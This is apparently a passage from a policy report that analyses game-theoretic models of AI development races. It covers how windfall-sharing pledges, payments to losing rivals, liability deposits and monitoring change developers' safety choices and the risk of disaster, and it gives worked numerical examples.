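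States pose a different difficulty because their fear of losing may have little to do with wealth. Shulman and Armstrong (2011), in an early outline of work on AI arms races, describe a country that gets advanced AI a few months before its rivals and uses it to speed up its research so much that it can safely disarm them, even if they have nuclear weapons. They expect states to push harder for the lead the more those states distrust a rival with such complete power or want that power for themselves. They think an agreement that averted an arms race and shared the benefits among all powers might be highly beneficial. But this agreement would also allow slower, more controlled development with stricter safety measures, and their case for it doesn't rely on states being easily satisfied.

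Suppose half the value of winning comes from wealth, a small part of which would nearly satisfy the loser, and half from a kind of power that the winner can't or won't divide. A 10 per cent share of the wealth is then worth only 0.43 to the loser instead of 0.86. Enmity is therefore 0.57, and the risk in the race from the tables is 56 per cent instead of 0. Even unlimited money could not lower enmity below 0.5 if the loser still minded the winner's power as much as before. Bostrom and colleagues want people to keep some guaranteed power, such as a set of inalienable rights, as well as a share of the wealth. If the loser believed it, such a guarantee would address the half of the loss that money can't reduce.

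### When the winner gives part of the prize away

The Windfall Clause sends the money to agreed good causes instead of to the losing team. In Bova and colleagues' model, the *pledged fraction*, τ, is the fraction of the prize that the winner must donate. *Donation enmity*, written d here, is how much a team dislikes the prize going to those causes, from 0 (as good as winning it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). At a donation enmity of 0.4, a team gets a payoff of 0.6 if the whole prize goes to those causes.

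Bova and colleagues note that donation enmity depends on how the scheme chooses its causes. It would probably differ between a scheme that can fund only highly effective charities and one that gives every competitor an equal say. They take its value as given, and nobody has measured it for an actual developer.

If the winner's system has a safety level of s, the payoffs are

winner: [(1 − τ) + τ(1 − d)]s

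loser: [(1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d)]s.

The winner values the part it keeps in full and the donated part at 1 − d. The loser also values the donated part at 1 − d, and it values the part its rival keeps at 1 − e, as before.

The winner's payoff simplifies to (1 − τd)s. Subtracting the loser's payoff from it leaves a gap of (1 − τ)es, since the donation is worth the same to both and cancels out. Dividing the gap by what winning is worth gives the new enmity:

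e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

For example, suppose enmity is 0.5, the pledged fraction is 0.5 and donation enmity is 0.4. Winning is now worth 0.8, with 0.5 from the half the winner keeps and 0.3 from the half it donates. Losing is worth 0.55, with 0.25 from the half the winner keeps and 0.3 from the donated half. The loser gets about 69 per cent of what the winner gets, up from 50 per cent, so enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.31.

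The effect on the leader's choice is easiest to see with public information, the case Bova and colleagues focus on. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.2 ahead in capability can choose a safety level of at most 0.4. If enmity falls to about 0.31, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.64. The second team would then have to go below 0.44 to overtake. Letting the leader win is worth 0.44 to the second team on the same scale, so it gains nothing by overtaking.

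### Why a smaller prize is not enough

The donation also lowers the value of winning from 1 to 1 − τd, but that alone doesn't improve safety. As with the worthless donation in the two-lab example, every payoff shrinks by the same factor, so the gain from an extra win and the loss from an extra disaster stay in proportion.

If teams regard a donation as no better than a disaster (d = 1), pledging it changes neither enmity nor safety. The multiplier becomes (1 − τ)/(1 − τ), which is 1 for any pledge short of the whole prize.

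Even a pledge to an unpopular cause lowers enmity between the teams, as long as donation enmity is below 1. This holds even if the loser would rather its rival had kept the money. Suppose enmity is 0.5, donation enmity is 0.8 and the pledge is half the prize. The pledge makes losing worse, lowering the loser's payoff in a safe race from 0.5 to 0.35. But it lowers the winner's payoff more, from 1 to 0.6, and enmity falls to 0.42.

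Bova and colleagues can ignore the probability of transformative AI for a similar reason. Even if firms think a windfall is unlikely, that probability multiplies all the payoffs equally, so the best choice of safety stays the same. Their result requires that no firm can win a windfall without facing the trade-off between speed and safety.

Equal shrinkage has no effect in the model only because teams lose just the prize in a disaster. Suppose each team also lost something it already had, such as an existing business, that it valued as much as the prize. With two teams, no information, an enmity of 1 and a capability range of 0.5, the risk would start at 50 per cent. A pledge to throw away half the prize would lower it to 25 per cent, because the prize would shrink but the business at stake would not. This extension is an original calculation, and it suggests that Bova and colleagues may understate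 how much a pledge can reduce risk for firms that already have a lot to lose.

### How much a donation lowers the risk

The paper's main example has two firms, a capability range of 2 and an enmity of 0.5. Bova and colleagues describe these settings as neither especially safe nor especially dangerous, and chart the firms' expected payoffs under different pledges. The disaster risks below are recalculated from their formula for public information.

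| Pledged fraction | Risk at donation enmity 0 | At 0.4 | At 0.8 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| 10% | 21% | 22% | 22% | 23% |
| 50% | 12% | 15% | 19% | 23% |
| 90% | 2% | 4% | 9% | 23% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | no stake left |

At a donation enmity of 0.4, pledging 10 per cent of the prize barely reduces the risk. Pledging half removes about a third of the risk, and only pledging the whole prize removes all of it, on average across the capabilities the firms might have. In the last column, a firm that pledged everything to a cause it regarded as worthless would get zero whatever happened, so the model doesn't determine how careful it would be.

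Bova and colleagues write that safety in their model is very responsive to the changes in enmity that a pledge causes. The recalculated figures support this for large pledges, but much less for small ones. The hypothetical $5 trillion firm in the 2020 Windfall Clause report would donate slightly less than 10 per cent of its profits. If those profits were the whole prize, it would fall in the second row of the table. A larger windfall would mean a larger fraction, but the report's schedule was designed to share wealth, and a schedule that works for that purpose can be much too mild to change how firms race.

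The starting point of 23 per cent also depends on what the firms know. If they had no information about capabilities, this race would be completely safe without any pledge, because the capability range is large compared with enmity. The importance of very large pledges is even clearer in a more dangerous race. With a capability range of 0.5, an enmity of 1 and public information, the risk is 83 per cent. At a donation enmity of 0.4, pledging half the prize lowers the risk to 73 per cent, and pledging 90 per cent of it lowers the risk to 28 per cent.

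### Paying a rival or paying a charity

If two teams value money in proportion to its amount and care only about their own share, giving the loser a fraction of the prize always reduces risk more than donating the same fraction, because the winner values the donation as much as the loser does. This holds even if both teams value the cause as highly as their own gains. In that case, donating 40 per cent of the prize lowers enmity from 1 to 0.6, whereas paying it to the loser lowers enmity to 0.33. In the race with no information and a capability range of 0.5, the risk is then 58 per cent with the donation and 25 per cent with the payment. If the teams value the cause only 60 per cent as highly as their own gains (a donation enmity of 0.4), the risk with the donation is 65 per cent.

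If teams would be satisfied with a small part of the prize, a payment to the loser reduces risk far more effectively and a donation far less. Bova and colleagues assume that a winner values half the prize half as much as the whole. A winner with modest wants would value half almost as much as the whole, and if the other half were donated, the loser would still have nothing of its own. Suppose that each team values its own part on the exponential scale used earlier, and gets a value of 0.6 if the whole prize goes to the agreed causes and proportionally less if only part of it does. In the same race, with an initial enmity of 1, a 90 per cent donation leaves a risk of about 59 per cent, because the 10 per cent that the winner keeps is still worth 0.86 to it. If the teams valued their own part in proportion to its size, the same donation would remove the risk entirely.

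## Would rivals sign a sharing pledge, and would the leader keep to it?

A pledge to donate most of the prize can make a race much safer, but it also reduces what each firm that signs can gain by winning. Bova and colleagues therefore test whether firms would sign voluntarily. They assume a firm signs if its expected payoff when everyone signs is at least as high as when nobody does, which means the extra safety must be worth at least as much to the firm as the profit it gives up.

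### What signing is worth

The main example is a two-firm race with a capability range of 2 and an enmity of 0.5. The firms decide whether to sign before they know which of them will lead, but they find out before choosing their safety levels. Without a pledge, the race avoids disaster 77 per cent of the time. If disaster is avoided, a firm gets 1 if it wins and 0.5 if it loses, or 0.75 on average. Each firm's expected payoff without a pledge is therefore 0.77 × 0.75, or about 0.58.

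If the winner has to donate the whole prize, the race is completely safe and both firms get 1 − d, where d is donation enmity. A firm gains by signing if 1 − d is more than 0.58. The highest donation enmity at which a full pledge pays is therefore

1 − (expected payoff without a pledge),

which is about 0.42 here. In other words, a firm would sign away the whole prize only if it thought the donation at least 58 per cent as good as keeping the money. A board that cared about nothing except shareholders' returns would refuse.

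Fear of disaster explains only part of this willingness. Bova and colleagues calculate that the limit would still be about 0.25 if the race were almost perfectly safe, because a firm that values the agreed causes enough would rather fund them for certain than risk losing to its rival. The danger of the race adds the other 0.17.

A partial pledge can be worse for the firms than either no pledge or a full one. At a donation enmity of 0.4, a firm's expected payoff is 0.578 with no pledge, 0.575 if the pledge is half the prize and 0.600 if it is the whole prize. The pledge has to reach about 65 per cent of the prize before the firms do better than they would with none. (These are original calculations from the paper's formulas.) Rivals who start with a small pledge to build trust, hoping to raise it later, might therefore be worse off at first than with no pledge.

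### Why danger makes signing more attractive

Danger makes a full pledge more attractive because it lowers a firm's expected payoff without a pledge, while the pledge is still worth 1 − d. Adding a third firm to the main example lowers each firm's expected payoff without a pledge from 0.58 to 0.46, which raises the limit on donation enmity to 0.54. That is above the enmity of 0.5, so firms might sign even if they would rather see a rival keep the prize than have it go to the agreed causes. In a race between two firms with a capability range of 0.5 and an enmity of 1, the limit is 0.92, so they need to like the donation only slightly better than a disaster.

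This result requires firms to know how dangerous the race is. If the two firms in the main example believed the risk of disaster was 5 per cent instead of 23, they would expect about 0.71 without a pledge and would refuse a full one at any donation enmity above 0.29. Overconfident developers are therefore less likely to sign, although they may need the pledge most. The result also requires that donation enmity not rise as the race becomes more hostile, but bitter rivals may find it harder to agree on causes they all value.

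Bova and colleagues advise policymakers not to make a race more dangerous in order to get firms to sign. If the talks failed or produced only a weak pledge, society could end up worse off.

### A pledge that binds only if everyone signs

If only one firm pledged, its rival would benefit without having to donate. Suppose firm A promises half the prize in the main example, at a donation enmity of 0.4, and firm B promises nothing. A's pledge gives both firms less reason to cut safety. B gets 0.55 instead of 0.5 from a safe win by A, and still keeps the whole prize if B wins.

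To prevent this free-riding, Bova and colleagues borrow from assurance contracts, in which people promise to pay for something they all want on condition that enough others do the same. In their version, the winner has to donate only if all its competitors have signed too. If B refused to sign, A's pledge would no longer apply, and both would be back in the more dangerous race. A firm can sign first without risk, because it owes nothing until every rival has signed.

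O'Keefe and colleagues raise the worry that investors may prefer firms that have not signed, because those firms can offer higher returns. More public-spirited firms would then find it harder to raise money and might be less likely to win. A pledge that takes effect only once every serious competitor has signed would ease this worry, because investors would have no unsigned competitor to back. But it would also give every competitor a veto. A state laboratory that refused to sign, or a company founded a year later, could leave the whole agreement without effect, so the firms would have to settle in advance who counts as a competitor.

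Companies sometimes make promises without waiting for their rivals. In October 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic said it would put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund if its stockholders approved. Anthropic said that earlier pledges by founders and employees brought the total to about a fifth of its stock. If both firms in the main example pledged a fifth of the prize at a donation enmity of 0.4, the risk of disaster would fall only from 23 to 20 per cent. Even at this size, the fund could serve the purposes Anthropic gave for it, which were to share wealth and perhaps help workers who lose their jobs. A rival would also struggle to judge how much it would value the donation, because Anthropic and OpenAI had not yet settled who would choose the beneficiaries of their plans,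 according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*.

### Signing after the firms know who is ahead

Firms might instead wait to pledge until they know each other's capabilities, which Bova and colleagues call a late pledge. The leader then knows what safety level, s, it would choose without a pledge. Its expected payoff without a pledge is also s, because a safe win is worth 1.

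If the pledge brings full safety, the leader gets 1 − τd, where τ is the pledged fraction. This has to be at least s, so τ can be at most (1 − s)/d. A smaller pledge may raise the leader's safety without making it complete, and the improvement then has to outweigh the donation. Together these conditions give the range of pledges that the leader would accept:

(2d − 1)/d² ≤ τ ≤ (1 − s)/d.

The lower limit matters only when donation enmity is above 0.5. At a donation enmity of 0.6, for example, a leader with a safety level of 0.5 would accept any pledge between 56 and 83 per cent. With a smaller pledge, it would lose more than it gained from the extra safety. The laggard accepts any pledge the leader accepts.

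If a leader has a safety level (s) of 0.6 and donation enmity (d) is 0.4, the upper limit is 1, so the leader would accept any pledge. The smallest pledge that brings full safety is (1 − s)/(1 − ds), or about 53 per cent of the prize. That pledge raises the leader's payoff from 0.60 to about 0.79 and, if enmity is 0.5, the laggard's from 0.30 to 0.55. Pledging more adds no safety, and a leader that pledged everything would be back at 0.60.

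A late pledge can be smaller because the firms know by then how close the race is. An early pledge has to allow for the firms turning out to be almost equal, in which case only a pledge of the whole prize would guarantee safety. Bova and colleagues conclude that late pledges are usually easier to agree on, except in very dangerous races, where firms would accept almost any pledge early on. They still recommend starting early, because it takes time to persuade every competitor and to do the safety research.

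O'Keefe and colleagues pointed out that a pledge costs a firm more as its windfall gets closer, which is still a drawback of signing late. The leader in the race model weighs that cost against the risk of losing its own prize in a disaster, and which matters more depends on the size of its lead. If the leader is so far ahead that it would choose full safety anyway, the upper limit on the pledge is zero.

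Firms may also know their own capabilities but not their rivals'. Bova and colleagues leave this case to later research, because a firm's decision to sign would then reveal something about its strength. Strong firms have the most to lose from a pledge, so refusing would be a sign of strength. In the main example, at a donation enmity of 0.4, roughly the stronger 46 per cent of firms would do better without a full pledge, and both firms would want one in only 29 per cent of races. (This original estimate ignores how a rival would react to a refusal.)

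### Would the leader stay in?

Bova and colleagues argue that early pledges are credible because firms seldom have reason to back out as they learn more. They accept that the eventual winner would like a weaker pledge, but maintain that it would still prefer the original to none. Their main example contradicts this. The table, calculated for this report, shows what happens after two firms have signed a full pledge at a donation enmity of 0.4 and then learn their capabilities.

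| Leader's advantage in capability | Share of races | Leader's payoff without the pledge | Leader's payoff with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 28% | Below 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 16% | 0.60 to 1 | 0.60 |
| Above 0.5 | 56% | 1 | 0.60 |

Signing the pledge beforehand makes sense because it raises each firm's expected payoff from 0.58 to 0.60. But in 72 per cent of races, the leader later regrets signing. The laggard always wants to keep the pledge, because it would get at most 0.5 without it.

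The paper reaches a more favourable conclusion because it compares an early pledge with a new late pledge designed to suit the leader, rather than with the pledge the leader has signed. It also averages the highest acceptable donation enmity over all possible leads. In the main example, this average is 0.59 for the late pledge and 0.42 for the early one. However, the 0.59 average counts every race in which the leader would be fully safe anyway as 0.5, although such a leader would accept a pledge above zero only if it liked the donation as much as the money. Counting those races as zero lowers the average to 0.31.

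Even so, letting the leader withdraw would do little harm in this example. Leaders want to leave when they are well ahead, but most of the danger is in close races, where they want to stay. If a leader could cancel the pledge after learning the firms' capabilities but before choosing its safety level, the risk of disaster would be about 3 per cent, compared with 23 per cent without a pledge. Each firm's expected payoff would rise to 0.68, because the firms would avoid donations that did not improve safety. This is another original calculation, and it assumes that a leader that keeps the pledge will pay if it wins.

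OpenAI's profit cap was an early promise that the company later revised. According to Vox's *How "windfall profits" from AI companies could fund a universal basic income*, OpenAI's first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and any profit beyond that would go to its nonprofit. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would switch to ordinary stock. It said the cap had made sense when one developer looked likely to dominate, but not with many strong competitors. Since October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit has held 26 per cent of the company and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

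In the race model, a shared pledge becomes more attractive as the number of competitors grows, yet OpenAI said it dropped the cap because competitors had arrived. The difference may be that the cap applied only to OpenAI. Sam Altman, its chief executive, also said that the company would benefit from access to more capital (Fortune, 2025), which fits the worry about investors. One company's account of its own decision is weak evidence, but it favours a pledge that all competitors sign together.

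### Would the winner pay?

Once a firm has won safely, the pledge has served its purpose, and the firm gains by breaking it. In the 53 per cent example, the winner gets 0.79 if it shares as promised and 1 if it keeps everything. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the same problem between the United States and China: whichever country built superintelligence first would no longer have any incentive to share.

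Bova and colleagues do not model whether the winner would keep the pledge, and their calculations assume that it always pays. They argue that firms gain so much from a pledge that they have a powerful incentive to find ways of making it credible, but this incentive doesn't show that they can.

Doubts about payment also weaken the pledge before anyone has won. If both firms think there is only an even chance that the winner will pay, a 53 per cent pledge affects their choices as much as a certain pledge of about 26 per cent. The leader's safety level then rises from 0.6 to 0.73 rather than to 1.

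*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as a course of action that an actor cannot abandon, or can abandon only at significant cost. Anthropic plans to give a public benefit fund a 5 per cent stake, and a further 2 per cent of its shares for each 50 per cent rise in the company's value, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). The further shares would not count as a commitment under this definition, because they are at the board's discretion.

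A contract might not make breaking a pledge costly enough either. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, concludes that a firm close to a windfall would usually find it cheaper to break the contract than to pay. If the firm broke it before the profits arrived, a judge might consider those profits too speculative to justify large damages. The student suggested partial fixes, such as promising shares instead of cash, but shelved the project in 2023.

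*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A penalty for breaking a promise may look severe today but seem trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. A government that plans to break its promise therefore has good reason to make it anyway and wait until the penalty matters less. A government that makes the promise sincerely may also change its mind once it has that much power. Rivals have similar reasons to doubt a firm that pledges to share an expected windfall.

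One of Patell and Guest's more promising options is escrow, in which the country hands over assets that it loses if it breaks its promise. In the 53 per cent example, a firm would have to deposit assets worth more than a fifth of the prize to deter it from breaking its promise if it won, which is probably far more than it could afford before winning. They also consider building the promise into the AI, so that the system would refuse to help its owner break the promise. But developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and rivals would have to be sure that the owner had no second, secret system without the restriction.

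## Does sharing still help when rivals choose when to deploy?

Teams in the 2013 race model choose a safety level once and cannot wait for their systems to become safer. Real developers can delay a release to do more safety work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models this decision for two developers close to deploying artificial general intelligence. Tan finds that fear of a disaster does not delay them, however bad the disaster would be, but that a promise to share enough of the prize does.

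### Why the cost of disaster drops out

In Tan's model, q is the probability that a deployment is safe, and it rises with the time, t, that developers spend on safety research:

q = 1 − exp(−λt),

where λ is how fast that research makes progress. If λ is 0.5 a year, q is 39 per cent after one year and 63 per cent after two, and it takes about 4.6 years to reach 90 per cent.

The first developer to deploy, the leader, pays an entry cost, I. If its AI is safe, the prize is worth V, and the other developer, the follower, gets the loser's share, σ. If the AI is unsafe, each developer loses D, which can be far larger than the prize. The expected payoffs are

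leader: (1 − σ)qV − (1 − q)D − I

follower: σqV − (1 − q)D.

A developer that expects its rival to deploy will go first once leading is worth more than following. Both payoffs contain the same disaster term, (1 − q)D, so it cancels out of the comparison. The developers therefore deploy once V reaches

I/((1 − 2σ)q).

A developer with no rival would deploy only if its own expected payoff was positive, which requires V to be at least

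(I + (1 − q)D)/((1 − σ)q).

This second threshold does rise with the cost of disaster. When it is the higher of the two, developers deploy over a range of values even though they expect to lose by deploying. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

Suppose the entry cost is 1, q is 0.9, a disaster lowers each developer's payoff by 10, and the follower gets no share. The developers deploy once the prize is worth 1.11, but the leader doesn't break even until it is worth 2.22. At a value of 1.5, the expected payoff is −0.65 for leading and −1 for following, so each developer would rather lead. If a disaster lowered each payoff by 100, the expected payoffs would be −9.65 and −10. Leading would still be better by 0.35, but the leader wouldn't break even until the prize was worth 12.2. A worse disaster therefore widens the range of prize values at which developers deploy at an expected loss,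 without delaying deployment.

For the same reason, Tan doubts that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that frightens everyone, would slow the race by itself. It might convince developers that D is larger than they thought, but D has no effect on when they deploy.

### The share that closes the range

Sharing delays deployment because it makes following more attractive and leading less so. The range closes when the two thresholds are equal. Writing X for the expected cost of disaster to each developer, (1 − q)D, this happens when

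I/(1 − 2σ) = (I + X)/(1 − σ),

which gives

σ = X/(I + 2X).

The next table shows how the thresholds move in the example, where X is 1.

| Loser's share | Prize value at which developers deploy | Prize value at which the leader breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 2.22 |
| 10% | 1.39 | 2.47 |
| 20% | 1.85 | 2.78 |
| 30% | 2.78 | 3.17 |
| 33.3% | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 40% | 5.56 | 3.70 |

As in the 2013 race model, small shares have little effect. A share of 10 per cent delays deployment slightly, but it also raises the leader's break-even value, because the leader keeps less of the prize. The range therefore narrows only from 1.11 to 1.08.

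Tan derives the same formula in a different way. A planner who cared equally about both developers would count the disaster twice, once for each developer, and so would wait to deploy until V reached (I + 2X)/q, which is 3.33 in the example. Tan then finds the share that makes competing developers wait just as long. The two methods agree because, at this share, the leader breaks even at the moment when leading and following are worth the same. Both payoffs are then zero, so the planner's total is zero too.

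With a larger share, the developers wait longer than the planner would. At 40 per cent, if the prize were worth 4, a developer would profit from going first but profit more from following, so each would prefer the other to pay the entry cost. Tan welcomes this extra delay as a margin for error, because nobody can observe q or D directly and the harm from waiting too long is limited and recoverable.

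The required share depends on how the expected cost of disaster compares with the entry cost. Tan suggests a windfall clause as the way to provide it, but his formula describes a payment to the follower, not a donation. If the two developers value the agreed causes equally, the fraction that the winner has to donate is X/(X + I(1 − d)), where d is donation enmity. (This formula and the last column below are original extensions of Tan's model.)

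| Expected cost of disaster, if the entry cost is 1 | Share the follower must get | Fraction the winner must donate, at a donation enmity of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 14% |
| 1 | 33% | 63% |
| 10 | 48% | 94% |

For a disaster on the scale that worries Tan, the expected cost would probably be many times the entry cost, so the follower would need nearly half the prize. The entry cost may also be small by the time developers are ready to deploy, because only money they have yet to spend should affect whether they lead or follow. But safety research lowers the share the follower needs. If a disaster costs 10, raising q from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the required share from 33 to 8 per cent.

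### Adding private liability

Tan's other remedy is a cost that falls only on the developer that deploys. The developer would put money in escrow or into a catastrophe bond, which pays out if a defined event occurs, before deployment. It would forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The penalty has to depend on an event before the disaster, because an existential disaster would leave nobody to collect it.

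If the liability is P, the deployment threshold becomes

(I + (1 − q)P)/((1 − 2σ)q).

P appears only in the leader's payoff, so it doesn't cancel. Without any sharing, a liability of 2D makes the developers wait as long as the planner would. Tan admits that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin. He thinks the rule is more useful for severe but survivable disasters and that a smaller liability would still delay deployment somewhat.

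His formula also seems to set a larger deposit than his description requires. In the formula, a developer pays the liability only when its AI turns out to be unsafe, but in his description an uncertified developer forfeits its deposit whether or not any harm follows. The two match only if certifiers reject every unsafe system and no safe one. If an uncertified developer were certain to lose its deposit, 2(1 − q)D would be enough, which is 2 in the example instead of 20.

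Tan recommends combining liability with sharing because a developer might accept even a large penalty in exchange for total dominance, and sharing makes dominance less valuable. His formulas provide another reason. Without sharing, the follower expects to lose (1 − q)D, and developers deploy as soon as leading is no worse than following. At that point the leader therefore expects to lose (1 − q)D too, however large the liability is. Liability can delay deployment until it is worthwhile for the two developers together, but only giving the follower a share stops the leader from deploying at a loss.

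Each remedy also reduces how much of the other is needed to match the planner's timing. In the example, a liability equal to D halves the required share, from 33 to 17 per cent. But if a disaster costs 100 and developers can post only a tenth of that, the required share falls only from 48 to 45 per cent. (These are original calculations from Tan's formulas.)

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes raising q instead. A voluntary intermediary would arrange deals in which labs share computing power or data, charge a fee on each deal and spend the money on safety research. As q rises, the leader's break-even value falls towards the deployment threshold. Kapelko proves that the range closes in finite time, provided that the funded research doesn't speed up AI capabilities too much and the follower has some share of the prize. In the example,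 if that share is 10 per cent, q would have to reach almost 99 per cent. The range might also close too late, because the deals make the labs' AI more valuable and so bring deployment closer.

### When the disaster term does not cancel

The cancellation assumes that the danger is the same whichever developer deploys. Tan relaxes this assumption by letting a developer believe that its own system is safer than its rival's. This adds a benefit to leading, which he calls the "saviour premium", equal to the harm from a disaster, D, times the difference between the two probabilities of safety. If a developer in the example puts its own probability of safety at 0.9 and its rival's at 0.85, it deploys once the prize is worth 0.56 instead of 1.11. If D were 20, it would deploy even a worthless AI to keep its rival from going first.

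Sharing can't correct this. With an even split, the advantage of leading is the difference in safety multiplied by (V/2 + D), minus the entry cost. In the case where the loss from a disaster is 20, this advantage is positive for a prize of any value. The result for an even split is an original derivation. Both developers may believe they are the safer one, although at least one must be wrong. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, each of whom has presented his company as a safer or better alternative to others.

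The cancellation also requires a rival that will deploy if the developer waits. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear stand-off, in which a state that doesn't strike can expect to survive, so a higher cost of war makes a first strike less attractive. He accepts that the same would hold for AI if reliable monitoring showed that a rival was years from being able to deploy. The leader could then ignore the rival and wait until deployment was worth its risk. But he expects the pressure to return once both are close to deploying, when a developer that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first, so he would combine monitoring with sharing.

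Between these extremes, a developer may be unsure what its rival will do. Let p be the probability that the rival deploys if the developer holds back, and suppose that otherwise nobody deploys and both get zero. The deployment threshold is then

(I + (1 − p)X)/((1 − σ − pσ)q).

When p is 1, this is Tan's threshold, and when p is 0, it is the threshold for a developer with no rival. With no sharing, an entry cost of 1, a q of 0.9 and an expected disaster cost of 10, the threshold is 1.11 if the rival is certain to deploy. It doubles to 2.22 if there is a one-in-ten chance that the rival will hold back, and reaches 6.67 at even odds. Tan's claim that the size of the disaster makes no difference therefore holds only when the rival is almost certain to deploy. However, the share that closes the range is the same for any p above 0, because at that share, following is worth zero when the leader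 breaks even.

This extension is original to this report. It probably understates the case for waiting, because if both developers waited, they could use the time to make their systems safer. Tan's thresholds have the same limitation because they compare payoffs at a single moment, and he leaves the value of waiting to later research.

### If the rival might hold back too

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study an earlier decision, in which two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated pace of development. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a chance x, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost, c. A country whose rival keeps to the normal pace therefore has no reason to accelerate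 as long as

(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c.

Suppose that A is 100, B is 0 and x is 0.2. A country that accelerates alone then gains an extra 30 on average, so a shared cost of 20 doesn't deter it. If the countries agree that the winner will hand over 20 of its 100, the gap between winning and losing shrinks to 60. The gain from accelerating alone falls to 18, which is less than the shared cost, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium.

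Mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium, whatever the shared cost c is. If its rival is already accelerating, a country bears c whichever pace it chooses, so c doesn't affect its choice, just as D doesn't in Tan's model. The papers therefore disagree mostly about what each country expects the other to do. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the situation before a race has begun, whereas his model treats the rival's acceleration as the default. That is accurate, but it also means he rules out mutual restraint by assumption.

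The two models differ on whether a worse disaster calls for a larger or smaller share. In Tan's model the share must be larger, because sharing is the only thing that delays deployment. In the example with two countries it can be smaller, because fear of disaster also discourages acceleration. A share of just under 17 per cent is enough there when the shared cost of a disaster is 20, but nearly 42 per cent is needed when it is 5.

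Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, so each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. Suppose AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any round and the countries' interim profits don't depend on their pace. A country that breaks the agreement has its advantage for only one round, which is worth 3 on average instead of 30, and it then bears the shared cost of 20. Restraint can therefore hold without sharing. But the threat works only if each country can detect the other's acceleration, and it weakens as AGI becomes imminent, because the country that accelerates first is more likely to win before its rival can respond.

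### Firms that can pause and resume

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms keep adjusting their pace, so a leader can slow down until safety research catches up. Slowing down removes the danger at least until its rival draws level. Because it changes the risk, the disaster term no longer cancels.

Fudenberg and Koh find three outcomes, depending on the rate at which disaster strikes while firms race. In an example where safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, the outcome changes at rates of 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, permanent restraint is not an equilibrium. Both firms would rather race together than slow down together, and a payment between them wouldn't change this, because firms that stay level earn the same with or without it. Above 1, restraint is an equilibrium and perpetual racing isn't. A leader gains by slowing for a while, even against a rival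 that never slows down, because the safety is worth more to it than the part of its lead it gives up.

Between the two lines, both racing and restraint are equilibria. At a rate of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing receives 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit rate, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing. It would slow down if it expected the rival to stop racing after catching up. Sharing could plausibly help here by making it less costly to lose the lead, though Fudenberg and Koh don't model payments between firms.

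High risk gives less protection if firms can hide their progress. Restraint is still possible, but it is also a Nash equilibrium for both firms to race, no matter how soon their new capabilities become visible.

An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies firms that can stop developing but can't start again. Here too, a higher risk makes firms stop sooner, provided that each sees at once when the other has stopped. If they find out only after a long delay, both may race until disaster. In one example, this becomes possible when the average delay exceeds 15 units of time. That limit is generous, because disaster takes only one unit on average to arrive.

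Firms' trust in each other also matters. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm might be an irrational type that never stops, like the rival in Tan's model. In the same example, if news takes an average of two units of time to arrive, firms race to disaster in every equilibrium when they see less than about a 9 per cent chance that their rival is rational. Between about 9 and 17 per cent, they may race or stop together. Above that, a firm gains by stopping first, since a rational rival will stop when it hears the news. These percentages follow from their formulas and depend heavily on their illustrative figures, in which stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever.

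The paper also has an example close to a sharing pledge. A parameter, γ, determines how strongly each firm's market share depends on being ahead. When γ is 0, the shares are always equal. With the values Fudenberg and Koh use in one chart, lowering γ from 1 to 0 makes the firms stop after about 1 unit of time instead of 3.5. A calculation made for this report from their formulas shows the probability of disaster falling from 78 to 22 per cent.

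With even shares, the firms stop exactly where they would if they decided together, so rivalry doesn't cause the remaining 22 per cent. It remains because a better system still earns more and the firms find the extra profit worth the danger, without counting harm to anyone else.

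## How much danger is left when the whole prize is shared?

The firms in the last example still ran a 22 per cent risk of disaster when their market shares were equal. Gan's model can measure this remaining danger for a group of labs. It assumes that arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and that a catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab stands to gain.

In one of Gan's cases, the prize goes to a lab at random, so each of three labs expects a third of it however fast it works. Each lab would expect the same share under a pledge to split the whole prize equally. Gan does not study sharing pledges, so this reading of his results and the calculations about sharing that follow from it are original to this report.

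### The price of another month

The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power (compute) between customers, safety research and capability research, the work that makes its models more powerful. Safety research always gets 5 per cent, so a lab chooses only how much compute to devote to capability research. Compute doubles every six months whatever the lab does, so cutting capability research causes less delay than it otherwise would. Labs that halve capability research from 50 to 25 per cent of compute finish the takeoff period in about 22 months instead of 18.

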